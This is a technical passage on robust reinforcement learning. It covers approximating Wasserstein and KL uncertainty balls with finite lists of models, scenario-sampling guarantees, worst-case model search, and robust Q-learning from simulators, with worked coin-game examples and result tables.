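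When the balls contain the true distributions, the worst expectation over each ball is a lower bound on the true expectation of every function of the next state. The bound therefore holds for V_list, even though the planner computes V_list from the same data used to build the balls. A confidence interval for one fixed function might not hold for a value function chosen after seeing the data.

Replacing the ball with an inner list removes this protection, because the 95 per cent confidence level applies to the ball and the hull of the list is usually smaller. In the three-outcome problem, a planner with the n = 10 grid can't claim with 95 per cent confidence that the risky policy earns at least 40, but can claim that it earns at least 38, the value after the check. An outer list keeps the coverage without a correction, since its hull contains the ball.

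The problem gets worse as data accumulates if the planner keeps the same grid. The radius shrinks like 1/√k, but the distance from P0 to the nearest grid distribution may not shrink at all. With P0 = (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), every distribution on the n = 10 grid is at least 0.1 away from P0. If the observed frequencies stay at P0, the radius falls below 0.1 at 738 observations and the list becomes empty. If the planner then adds P0 to the list, P0 is the only member, and the planner again trusts the estimate completely, although the true distribution almost certainly differs from it.

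To refine the grid as fast as the W_1 ball shrinks, n has to grow in proportion to √k. For the 11 outcomes of the coin game, the size of the full grid grows roughly like n^10, so doubling the number of observations multiplies it by about 32.

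## Keeping the list short

The full grid is long because it has to approximate every distribution in the ball for every value function with a given slope. A planner can shorten the list by relaxing these requirements. If the plausible models form a small family, the list only has to cover that family. If a guarantee for most models is enough, random draws can replace the grid. If the list only has to work for one decision problem, the planner can search for the models that matter in that problem.

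### Covering a parameter instead of a ball

Sester and Decker bound the error for a family of next-state distributions with a parameter θ, which may stand for one number or several. Let L_θ be the largest W_1 distance between two members of the family per unit of distance between their parameters. Let h be the covering radius, the largest distance from any allowed parameter to the nearest one on the list. The worst-case values over the list and over the whole family then differ by at most

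(L_r + γL_V) · L_θ · h / (1 − γ)

The worst parameter is within h of a listed one, so their distributions are at most L_θ·h apart. The rest of the proof uses the slope bound and the contraction argument. Every listed distribution belongs to the family, so the proof doesn't need the pull towards the centre that the probability grid required. Sester and Decker also show that the error still goes to zero if the distributions merely vary continuously over a closed and bounded parameter set, but that result gives no rate.

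In the coin game, suppose the player knows that the ten coins are independent and share a probability p of heads between 0.5 and 0.6. Raising p by 0.1 moves the distribution by a W_1 distance of 1, so L_θ = 10. A list of 11 values, 0.01 apart, has a covering radius of 0.005. With γ = 0.95 and a reward slope of 2, the bound is at least

2 × 10 × 0.005 / 0.05 = 2

This assumes a flat value function. With L_V = 2, the upper limit in this game, the bound is 3.9. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 201 values of p with a flat value function and 391 with L_V = 2. The probability grid needed about 8 × 10^42 distributions for the same guarantee, although it covered a much larger set.

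The actual error is far below the bound. For the whole range of p, the worst-case value at five heads is about 4.43. A list with only the two endpoints gives 4.57, which is 0.14 too high. This list omits the worst p for a player who sits out, which is about 0.55. At that p, the next throw tends to show five or six heads, where the player again has no good bet. The 11-value list contains 0.55, and its error is below 0.01.

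However, these errors are all relative to the family, which is smaller than the ball, and refining the list never closes the gap between the two. In the three-outcome example with g = (0, 3, 4), the worst mean was 2.08 over the family of two-coin distributions inside the ball and 1.9 over the whole ball. In the repeated problem with γ = 0.95, the worst-case value is therefore 41.6 for the family and 38 for the ball, however many values of p the planner lists.

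The reported value may therefore be too high if the true law is inside the ball but outside the family. This could happen in the coin game if someone manipulates the throws so that the coins are no longer independent. Varying p between 0.5 and 0.6 from throw to throw would not cause this problem, since the rectangular guarantee already allows it.

A parameter grid can also handle large state spaces. In the inventory problem of Li and colleagues, the state records the stock on hand and the outstanding orders at every stage of a supply chain, but the only uncertain parameter is the customer arrival rate. They list a few rates and describe the resulting policy as robust "in some sense" to every rate. How far that claim holds depends on how closely the listed rates are spaced because, as with the coins, mixing two of them doesn't reproduce the rates between them.

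The number of points in a parameter grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Eleven values for each of five parameters give 161,051 combinations, and the covering radius is √5 times as large as with one parameter.

### What random draws guarantee

Drawing models at random requires a probability distribution over them. This can be a Bayesian posterior, which combines prior beliefs with the data, or the distribution of a varying condition such as the weather. The scenario optimisation method turns such draws into a guarantee.

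For a fixed policy, the planner draws N whole models independently, computes the policy's value under each and reports the smallest. The chance that every draw misses the 1 per cent of models under which the policy does worst is 0.99^N, which first falls below 1 per cent at N = 459. With 459 draws, the planner can therefore be 99 per cent confident that the policy earns at least the reported value under 99 per cent of the models.

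Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, give the general formula. With confidence β, the reported level holds for at least a share

(1 − β)^(1/N)

of the models. The number of states and the number of parameters do not appear in it. Raising the share to 99.9 per cent takes 4,603 draws at the same confidence, and no finite number of draws raises it to 100 per cent. The guarantee also depends on the distribution behind the draws. If next year's weather differs from the historical record, the stated share no longer applies.

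The simple formula requires the planner to fix the policy before drawing the models, because a policy trained on certain models tends to do better on them than on new ones. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, compute a single policy against all the sampled models, and use a version of scenario theory that accounts for using the same models to train the policy and to bound its performance. They warn that policies with unlimited memory may be optimal for the sampled models but do poorly on new ones. Their problem keeps one model fixed for the whole run, so it has the computational difficulties of planning against a list of whole models.

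Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, instead split the sample. In most of their tests, they use 300 models to train a policy and another 300 to verify it. With 99 per cent confidence, at most 2.7 per cent of new models give a value worse than the certified level. The simple formula would give 1.5 per cent, but it applies only if the planner can compute the policy's value under each sampled model exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues have to estimate the transition probabilities from up to a million trajectories per model, and the larger figure allows for some of these estimates being wrong.

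One of the six test problems is a drone that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The trained policy succeeds with probability at least 0.711 under every verification model, and the certified level is 0.710. On new models, the policies' values fall below the certified levels in only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of cases across the six problems. A planner who finds the certified level too low can raise it by discarding the worst verification results, but this also raises the risk bound, from 2.7 to 5.2 per cent if five are discarded and to 7.5 per cent if ten are.

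Badings and colleagues use between 1,000 and 25,000 samples, but they assume that the operator observes the weather before each flight and can choose a new policy for it. For a drone model with 900 random parameters and 5,000 samples, they conclude with 99.99 per cent confidence that, on at least 90.6 per cent of days, some policy reaches the target with a probability of at least 0.9. This result does not provide a single policy that works on all those days, so it can't replace a robust policy for a ball.

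### Why uniform draws miss the worst corner

A planner who has a ball but no distribution over models might draw uniformly from the ball. This works fairly well in the three-outcome example. For g = (0, 3, 4), about 14 per cent of uniform draws from the W_1 ball of radius 0.2 lower the nominal mean by at least half as much as the worst distribution in the ball does, and about 0.6 per cent lower it by at least nine-tenths as much.

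In higher dimensions the proportions collapse. Take m equally likely states on a line, one unit apart, and a W_1 radius of at most 1/m. Let u_1, …, u_(m−1) be the changes in the cumulative probabilities. The W_1 distance is the sum of their absolute values, so the ball consists of all changes whose absolute values add up to at most ε. If g jumps only once, as the payoff of a bet does, its mean depends on just one of these changes, and the worst distribution uses the whole radius on it. The share of the ball's volume that provides at least a fraction s of the protection is

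½ · (1 − s)^(m−1)

With 11 states, only one uniform draw in 2,048 provides half of the protection, and one in 20 billion provides nine-tenths. The ball has 20 corners, one for each direction of movement between two neighbouring states, and a list of them replaces the ball without error. Uniform draws do badly because in nearly all of the ball's volume, the adversary spreads the radius over many small changes, most of which do little to lower the mean of g.

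The scenario guarantee remains valid here, but it offers little protection against the worst case. In the 11-state example, covering 99 per cent of the ball's volume gives less than a third of the protection that covering the whole ball would. A planner with 459 draws can have a correct guarantee for 99 per cent of the models and still be far from the ball's worst-case value. The random support points that Lei and Mehrotra consider have a similar weakness in high dimensions.

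A posterior makes the volume of a set of models meaningful, because it measures how plausible each region is. Lobo, Cousins and colleagues, in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline RL*, look for the policy that guarantees the highest return with posterior probability above 1 − δ. Instead of the minimum over a list, their Bellman operator takes a low quantile of the expected next value over the posterior. This gives a lower bound on the return they want to maximise.

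They compare this operator with the usual approach, which plans for the worst model in a credible region. This region is a set that contains the true distribution with a given posterior probability. It has to contain the true distribution in every direction, whereas the quantile only has to be right for one value function. For large samples, 100 states and a 5 per cent level, their theorem implies that every credible region extends, in at least one direction, at least 6.8 times as far as the quantile requires. A policy based on the region can therefore be needlessly cautious.

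The quantile still has to be low enough to cover all state–action pairs at once. The performance analysis by Lobo and colleagues uses a level of δ divided by twice the number of pairs. For the 33 pairs of the coin game and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.0008. A planner would then need roughly 1,300 posterior draws per pair to expect one below the quantile.

### Searching for the worst model

The exact list with one distribution per state–action pair, described earlier for the coin game, was out of reach because finding it required the ball's value function. A planner can approach this list step by step. The search starts with the nominal model as the only entry for each pair and repeats the following steps:

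1. Solve the robust problem for the current list. Call the resulting value function V_k.
2. For every state–action pair, find the distribution in the ball with the smallest expectation of r + γV_k.
3. Use these expectations to compute T_ball V_k. If V_k exceeds it by at most (1 − γ)τ in every state, stop. The error in the worst-case value is then at most τ.
4. Otherwise, add the distributions from step 2 to the list and return to step 1.

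The second step uses the exact solvers for Wasserstein and KL balls. The stopping rule is the check with one exact update, which follows from the contraction property. Sester and Decker use the same property to compute reference values for their coin game. They stop value iteration once two successive rounds differ by at most 10^(−11), which limits the remaining error to 2 × 10^(−10).

Optimisation researchers call this kind of search an exchange method. It addresses semi-infinite problems, which have finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value over a ball is the largest V that satisfies

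V(s) ≤ E_P[ r(s,π(s),s') + γV(s') ]

for every state s and every P in the ball. An exchange method keeps finitely many of these constraints, solves the smaller problem and adds the constraints that the solution violates most. Rickard and colleagues also start from a semi-infinite problem, but they pick the constraints at random. Cutting-surface methods follow the same pattern as exchange methods. Each new model adds a surface that cuts away part of the current overestimate. With the policy fixed, the surfaces are flat and the search is a cutting-plane method.

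The following convergence proof is a derivation from the properties of the robust Bellman operator, and it applies to both kinds of ball. In every round,

V_ball ≤ V_(k+1) ≤ T_ball V_k ≤ V_k

The first and last inequalities hold because the lists lie inside the ball. For the middle one, note that the new list contains the worst distributions for V_k. Under them, the expectations with V_(k+1) are no higher than with V_k, since a longer list can only lower the values. It follows that

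‖V_(k+1) − V_ball‖ ≤ γ ‖V_k − V_ball‖

Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ, so the search never needs more rounds than ordinary value iteration over the ball from the same starting point.

The proof assumes finitely many states, an exact solution of each list problem and an exact worst distribution for every pair. If the solver instead returns a distribution whose expectation is up to c above the true minimum, the error eventually falls to at most c/(1 − γ). A Wasserstein ball has only finitely many corners to add, so a solver that always returns a corner makes the search exact after finitely many rounds. A KL ball with a curved boundary has no such limit on the number of additions, but the factor γ still applies.

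In the repeated three-outcome problem with γ = 0.95 and the W_1 ball of radius 0.2, the search begins with P0 and a value of 50. The worst distribution for this value function is (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), and one exact update gives 1.9 + 0.95 × 50 = 49.4. The value falls by 0.6, so the error is at most 12. After the planner adds this distribution, the list value is 38. Another exact update leaves it unchanged, so the list is now exact and the search stops. Value iteration over the ball, starting from 50, would take 94 rounds to come within 0.1 of 38.

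The search is this fast because the value is the same in every state, so the worst distribution never changes. In general, it can change when the values of later states fall. Suppose positions 0, 1 and 2 are worth 2, 3 and 4.5 under the nominal model, and P0 and the ball are as before. The worst distribution then moves a mass of 0.2 from position 2 to position 1. But suppose the value of position 2 depends on a later uncertain move, whose worst case lowers it to 3.5. Once the list includes that worst case, moving the mass from position 1 to position 0 lowers the expected value more. After the first addition to the list, the expected value is 2.775, compared with 2.675 for the ball. A second addition removes the difference.

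The planner can keep the list at one distribution per pair by discarding the older entries in each round. The convergence proof still holds, and each list problem becomes an ordinary MDP. The planner can also save work by searching only at the actions that the current policy chooses, which takes one ball problem per state. For any positive tolerance, this version also stops after finitely many rounds and gives a guarantee for the final policy, but the factor γ no longer bounds its progress.

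Since the search needs a solver for the ball, it saves little time when that solver is fast. It is more useful when each exact update is slow, or when the planner wants a short list of damaging models to inspect. The final list is reliable only for the problem it was built for, so the planner has to run the search again if the rewards or the discount factor change.

The search also works with the other two approaches. A planner with 10,000 posterior draws can start with a few and add only those that turn out to be worst. For the coin family, a search over p that starts from 0.5 and 0.6 would add a value near 0.55 and remove nearly all of the error. But a parametric family is usually not convex, so a search over several parameters can get stuck at a local minimum. The same can happen in a Wasserstein ball over continuous states. The measured gap is then too small, and the search may stop with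 a value that is too high. Using a lower bound on the worst expectation avoids this problem, even if the bound is loose.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter grid | Bounds the error for the whole family, but not for a ball around it | Grows exponentially with the number of parameters | Too high for the family, and possibly much too high for a ball that contains it |
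| Random draws | Holds with a stated confidence for a stated share of the models | Independent of the number of states for a given share, but can be exponential for the worst case | Too high for the worst case, by an unknown amount |
| Worst-case search | Bounds the error for the whole ball | One ball problem per state–action pair in each round, plus solving the list problem | Too high until the search ends, by at most a computable amount if the solver finds the true worst case |

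## Learning from simulators of the listed models

The planning methods so far compute expectations from known transition probabilities. A simulator often returns only a next state and a reward per run, without these probabilities. Sester and Decker give a Q-learning algorithm that works from these samples alone, provided the learner has a simulator for every listed model and can start each one from any state with any action.

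### One update, step by step

The learner keeps a value estimate Q(s,a) for every state–action pair. For every pair and every candidate model, it also keeps a record of the next states and the average reward seen so far. The reward is a fixed function r(s,a,s') that all candidates share, but the learner doesn't have to know it. One update has five steps:

1. Pick a state–action pair (s,a).
2. Score every candidate on its past samples at (s,a). The score is the average reward plus γ times the average, over the recorded next states y, of the highest current estimate Q(y,b). Select the candidate with the lowest score.
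3. Draw one fresh next state from every candidate and observe its reward.
4. Take the fresh next state y and reward R of the selected candidate, and move Q(s,a) part of the way towards R + γ max over b of Q(y,b).
5. Add the fresh samples of all candidates to the records.

The samples from the other candidates do not affect Q(s,a) in this round, but the learner needs them to detect when another candidate has become the worst. The learner only compares N averages, whereas Neufeld and Sester's algorithm for a Wasserstein ball has to search for the best λ at every step, using the nominal probabilities.

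### Why the selection comes first

A simpler method would skip the records, draw one next state from each simulator and use the lowest resulting target. This would make the learner far too cautious. Suppose the list contains two simulators, both copies of the nominal model in the three-outcome example, with P0 = (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and g = (0, 3, 4). Both means are 2.5, so the worst mean over the list is 2.5. But the lower of two independent draws averages 1.75, which is below the worst mean over the whole W_1 ball, 1.9.

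The minimum is biased downwards because the lowest average tends to come from a simulator whose draws happened to be low. Averaging several draws per simulator reduces the bias, and adding simulators increases it. With 100 draws from each copy of a simulator, the expected lowest average is about 2.42 for two copies and about 2.26 for 11. Small samples had the opposite effect in the KL formula, where they made the learner less cautious than intended.

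The algorithm does not use the fresh sample to select the candidate, so the sample's expected target equals the selected candidate's true target under the current value estimates. This is never below the worst candidate's target, so selecting the wrong candidate makes the target too high on average. The error vanishes as the records grow.

### When the estimates converge

Sester and Decker prove that the estimates converge with probability one to Q_list, the optimal worst-case values over the list. As in Neufeld and Sester's algorithm, the step sizes at each pair must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, so the learner must visit every pair infinitely often. If it does, step sizes of (n + 1)^(−ω) after n visits satisfy both conditions for ½ < ω ≤ 1.

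The proof uses the law of large numbers to show that the records approach the true models. The selected candidate's true score therefore approaches the lowest true score among the candidates, so the average update is a robust Bellman update plus an error that goes to zero. Because the robust Bellman operator is a contraction, these updates move the estimates towards its fixed point, while the shrinking step sizes average out the sampling noise.

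Visiting every pair can take very long if the learner follows a single trajectory, in which the selected candidate's next state becomes the current state. Occasional random actions ensure that the learner tries every action in the states it reaches, but it may reach some states only rarely. In the ten-coin game, all ten coins land tails once in 1,024 throws if they are fair, and once in about 9,500 if they land heads with probability 0.6. Sester and Decker give a general lower bound on the number of visits. If the learner explores 5 per cent of the time, this bound guarantees a visit to every pair, with 95 per cent confidence, only after about 4 trillion updates. They also show that the guarantees still hold if the learner instead draws each pair uniformly at random. In the coin game, every pair then gets one update in 33 on average.

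Data from one real environment can't replace the simulators. Even a long log contains samples from only one transition law, so the learner can't use it to find out what would have happened in the same state under the other candidates. Real data can still be useful for fitting the candidates, as in the stock experiment.

### The error certificate

Convergence alone doesn't tell the learner when to stop. For this purpose, Sester and Decker derive an error bound that the learner can compute after any number of updates T:

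‖Q_T − Q_list‖ ≤ R_T / (1 − γ) + C_r · e_T / (1 − γ)²

Here C_r is the largest absolute reward, or any known upper bound on it. The residual R_T is the largest change that one robust Bellman update would make to Q_T if the recorded frequencies were the true models. By the contraction property, Q_T is within R_T/(1 − γ) of the exact solution for the recorded frequencies.

The other term covers the difference between the recorded frequencies and the true models. With probability at least 1 − p_fail, the absolute errors in the frequencies add up to at most e_T for every pair and every candidate. Rewards plus discounted values lie between −C_r/(1 − γ) and C_r/(1 − γ), so these errors change an expectation by at most e_T · C_r/(1 − γ). Contraction contributes the remaining factor 1/(1 − γ). For m states, A actions and N candidates, e_T is the largest value over all pairs of

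min { 2, √( (2/n) · ln( π² · N · m · A · (2^m − 2) · n² / (6 p_fail) ) ) }

where n is the number of visits to the pair. The bound holds for all T at once, so the learner can check it after every update and stop when it is small enough.

The learner can remove the residual by running robust value iteration on its records, but the estimation term is harder to reduce. In the coin game with two candidates, there are 33 pairs, γ is 0.95 and C_r is 1. After 100,000 visits to every pair, e_T is 0.028 at 95 per cent confidence. The estimation term is then 0.028 × 400, or about 11, if values are known only to lie between −20 and 20, the range implied by the reward bounds. Reducing it to 1 takes about 15 million visits per pair, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1.9 billion.

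Knowing the range of the values gives a smaller estimation term. In this game, the optimal worst-case values over a list that includes the fair coins lie between 0 and 7.73, so the reward plus discounted value varies by at most 9.34. An error in the frequencies changes an expectation by at most half this range times e_T. Using this limit instead of the one based on C_r/(1 − γ) lowers the estimation term from 11 to 2.6, which is still a large error for values of this size.

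If the list stands in for a ball and has a one-step gap of δ, the total error is

‖Q_T − Q_ball‖ ≤ R_T / (1 − γ) + C_r · e_T / (1 − γ)² + δ / (1 − γ)

A longer list can reduce δ, and it raises e_T only through the logarithm of N. The estimation term is 11.1 with two candidates, 11.3 with 11 and 12.8 with a million. But every update queries all the candidates, so 100,000 visits to each of the 33 pairs take 6.6 million simulator calls with two candidates, 36.3 million with 11 and 3.3 trillion with a million.

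With a fixed budget of simulator calls, a longer list leaves fewer samples per candidate. At 200,000 calls per pair, the estimation term is 11.1 with two candidates and 25.4 with 11. For coins with a probability of heads between 0.5 and 0.6, the longer list reduces the approximation error at five heads from 0.14 to less than 0.01. This reduction is far smaller than the increase in the estimation term, so the longer list makes the certificate worse.

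### The coin-toss runs

The actual errors are much smaller than the certificate. Sester and Decker run the algorithm on the coin game with 2, 5 and 11 candidates, whose probabilities of heads are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 0.6. Each run follows one trajectory for a million updates, and the share of random actions falls from 100 to 5 per cent. For comparison, they run a version that knows the candidates' probabilities and expected rewards. It always selects and samples only the worst candidate for the current estimates.

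| Candidates | Error, models unknown | Time | Error, models known | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.27 s | 0.091 | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.69 s | 0.077 | 0.18 s |
| 11 | 0.073 | 1.33 s | 0.076 | 0.19 s |

The error is the maximum over the 33 pairs, averaged over five runs. Its standard deviation between runs is 0.02 to 0.04, so the table doesn't show that longer lists are easier to learn. Estimating the models makes no clear difference to the error, which suggests that most of the error comes from noise in the sampled updates. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates if the models are unknown, and hardly at all if they are known. The learned policy matches the exact one in all 30 runs.

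The certificate would be useless in these runs. On average, fewer than 1,000 throws in a trajectory of a million have no heads, and these are split among three actions. At least one of the three corresponding state-action pairs therefore typically has fewer than 330 visits, which makes the estimation term larger than 160.

The errors in the table are measured relative to the list, so they exclude the error from replacing the full family with the list. With two candidates, the learning error of 0.094 and the list error of 0.14 can add up to about 0.23 for the family of coins between 0.5 and 0.6.

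If the candidates' probabilities are known, there is little reason to learn from samples. Robust value iteration would reach an error of 0.07 in fewer than 100 rounds, and with two candidates each round takes only 726 multiplications.

### A safe or a risky action

A learner with simulators can also use empirical robust planning, which estimates the models from samples and then solves the estimated robust problem exactly. Sester and Decker compare this method with their algorithm on a problem with a single decision. The safe action pays 0.10. The risky action pays 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and two simulators give different probabilities of success. Both methods use the same 20 samples of the risky action from each simulator. The regret is the average loss in worst-case value from choosing the wrong action.

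| Success probabilities | Better action | Regret, Q-learning | Regret, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.61 | Risky | 0.039 | 0.062 |
| 0.60 and 0.45 | Safe | 0.056 | 0.016 |

In the first case, the risky action has a worst-case value of 0.20, and a wrong choice lowers the worst-case value by 0.10. The Q-learner makes the wrong choice 39 per cent of the time and the planner 62 per cent. In the second case, the risky action has a worst-case value of −0.10, and a wrong choice lowers the worst-case value by 0.20. The Q-learner makes the wrong choice 28 per cent of the time and the planner 8 per cent.

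The planner uses the lower of two noisy averages, so its estimates have the downward bias described above. In the first case, its estimate for the risky action averages about 0.09, just below the safe payoff, although the true value is 0.20. With a step size of 1/n for the nth sample, the Q-learner's estimate is never lower than the planner's on the same data. The two estimates move apart by 2/n whenever both simulators have had the same number of successes and, in the next draw, the first succeeds and the second fails. The Q-learner therefore takes the risky action whenever the planner does, and sometimes when the planner doesn't. These additional risky choices improve its results if the risky action is right and worsen them otherwise.

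So the experiment doesn't show that Q-learning estimates the worst case more accurately. In the first case, its mean squared error is slightly larger, at 0.0484 compared with 0.0468. The result also depends on the step size. Steps of n^(−0.6), the rule from the coin-toss runs, give recent samples more weight. With these steps, the Q-learner still makes the wrong choice about 12 per cent of the time after 1,000 samples per simulator, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for the planner.

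The planner can avoid the downward bias by splitting its samples. It selects the worst simulator on one half, evaluates that simulator on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In the first case, this lowers its regret at 20 samples from 0.062 to 0.041, close to the Q-learner's 0.039.

### Continuous states and mixtures of simulators

None of these guarantees carries over directly to continuous states. The learner may never visit the same state twice, so it can't build a record for each pair. The certificate also fails, because e_T depends on the least-visited pair and grows with the number of states.

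The usual remedy is to approximate the value function by a formula with adjustable parameters. Li and colleagues explain why this can fail for robust problems even if the formula is a weighted sum of fixed features. The robust Bellman operator shrinks the largest difference between two value functions over all states, but fitting the features to its output is a projection that minimises an average squared difference. Together, the two steps may not bring value functions closer, and the estimates can diverge. Minimising the error in the Bellman equation directly doesn't solve the problem, because the minimum over models makes that error a non-convex function of the parameters.

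An earlier convergence proof rules out divergence by imposing a restrictive condition. The set must contain a nominal model, and no other model in the set may raise the nominal probability of any next state by a factor of 1/γ or more. At γ = 0.95, this limits increases to about 5 per cent. In the three-outcome example, the probability of position 0 could rise from 0.25 to at most 0.263, while the W_1 ball allows 0.45.

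Li and colleagues avoid this condition by using the s-rectangular mixtures described earlier, in which the adversary chooses only how to weight K given simulators in each state. Restricting these weights makes the learner less cautious.

They illustrate such a restriction with a drone flying in changing wind. The planner can estimate a nominal distribution for the wind parameters from weather records, but the true distribution may differ. The planner draws K wind conditions from the nominal distribution, builds a simulator for each, and allows every weighting of the simulators within a chosen divergence of equal weights. The error relative to allowing every wind distribution within that divergence of the nominal one shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many simulators. The error depends on the number of wind parameters but not on the number of states.

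If the divergence is KL, this construction is also an inner approximation of a KL ball. This follows from the convexity of KL and is not a result from the paper. The divergence between two mixtures of the simulators is at most the divergence between their weights, so every permitted mixture lies in the KL ball of the same radius around the equal mixture. The approximation can be loose. Suppose two simulators have next-state distributions (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), whose equal mixture is the nominal model of the three-outcome example. For g = (0, 3, 4) and a radius of 0.05, the worst mean is 2.31 over the permitted mixtures and 2.01 over the KL ball. Allowing all weights lowers the worst mean over mixtures to 1.9, the first simulator's mean.

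For a fixed policy, the learning method alternates between two tasks. It first estimates the values under the current weights by fitting a sum of features to simulated transitions. It then shifts weight towards the simulators with low estimated values. If all weights are allowed, the new weight of simulator k in state s is proportional to

exp( −H_k(s) / λ )

where H_k(s) is a weighted sum of the past value estimates for simulator k and λ controls how sharply the weights react. This is the same exponential form as the worst distribution in a KL ball. The learner computes the weights only in the states it visits, so it needs no table of states. It finally averages the value estimates over all rounds. An outer loop uses these estimates to improve the policy.

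The method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, apart from logarithmic factors, to estimate the worst-case values to within ε with high probability, and the same order to find a policy within ε of the best. No method can improve on this rate, because ordinary MDPs already require it. The number of rounds grows only with ln K. Each simulated transition uses one simulator, drawn according to the current weights, whereas Sester and Decker query every simulator at each update.

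These rates hold only if the features can represent the values, because drawing more samples doesn't remove representation error. The influence of the starting state on the simulated process must also decay geometrically. A rate of 1/ε² doesn't determine how many samples a particular problem needs, because it omits factors that depend on the discount factor and the features.

### Neural networks

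Even this guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the features. Sester and Decker outline how a learner could still train on a list of simulators. For each training pair, it draws M next states from every simulator, averages the reward plus discounted value over each simulator's draws, and takes the lowest average as the target. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. A second copy of the network, updated more slowly, provides the values in the targets, which makes training more stable. The computation per training pair grows in proportion to the number of simulators.

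The exact robust Bellman operator is still a contraction here, but this doesn't guarantee that training converges, because training a network doesn't apply the operator exactly. Sester and Decker leave convergence open and report no experiments with this version. The bounds for replacing a ball by a list assume finitely many states and don't cover training errors. The targets are also biased downward because they use a minimum of noisy averages, and this bias shrinks only as M grows. Splitting the M draws into one batch for selecting the simulator and another for computing the target would remove this bias, as it does for the planner, but it wouldn't make the training converge.

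The robust deep Q-network of Lu and colleagues uses a ball around one reference model, so it doesn't fill this gap. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) also uses a ball around one reference model, but avoids fitting a value function to all states. Its method builds a tree of possible futures from the current state and applies a worst-case update at each node. The method works with several distances, including KL and Wasserstein, and covers uncertain rewards as well as transitions. After n simulated trajectories, the error in the value of the current state is of order 1/√n, the same as without robustness. The paper tests the method on two small problems, a gambling game and a walk across a frozen lake.

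Training against an adversary is an older approach. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes many robust methods that train a second agent to disturb the first. The disturbances stand in for natural differences between training and deployment. With a list of simulators, the second agent would only choose which simulator produces the next state.

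Such an adversary would also be useful for testing a trained network. In the rectangular worst case, the model can change at every step, so running the policy in each simulator separately doesn't cover it. For a fixed policy, finding the worst sequence of simulators is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the rewards negated. The policy's expected return against any trained adversary is an upper bound on its worst-case value, apart from sampling error. A stronger adversary might push the return lower, so the bound doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance.
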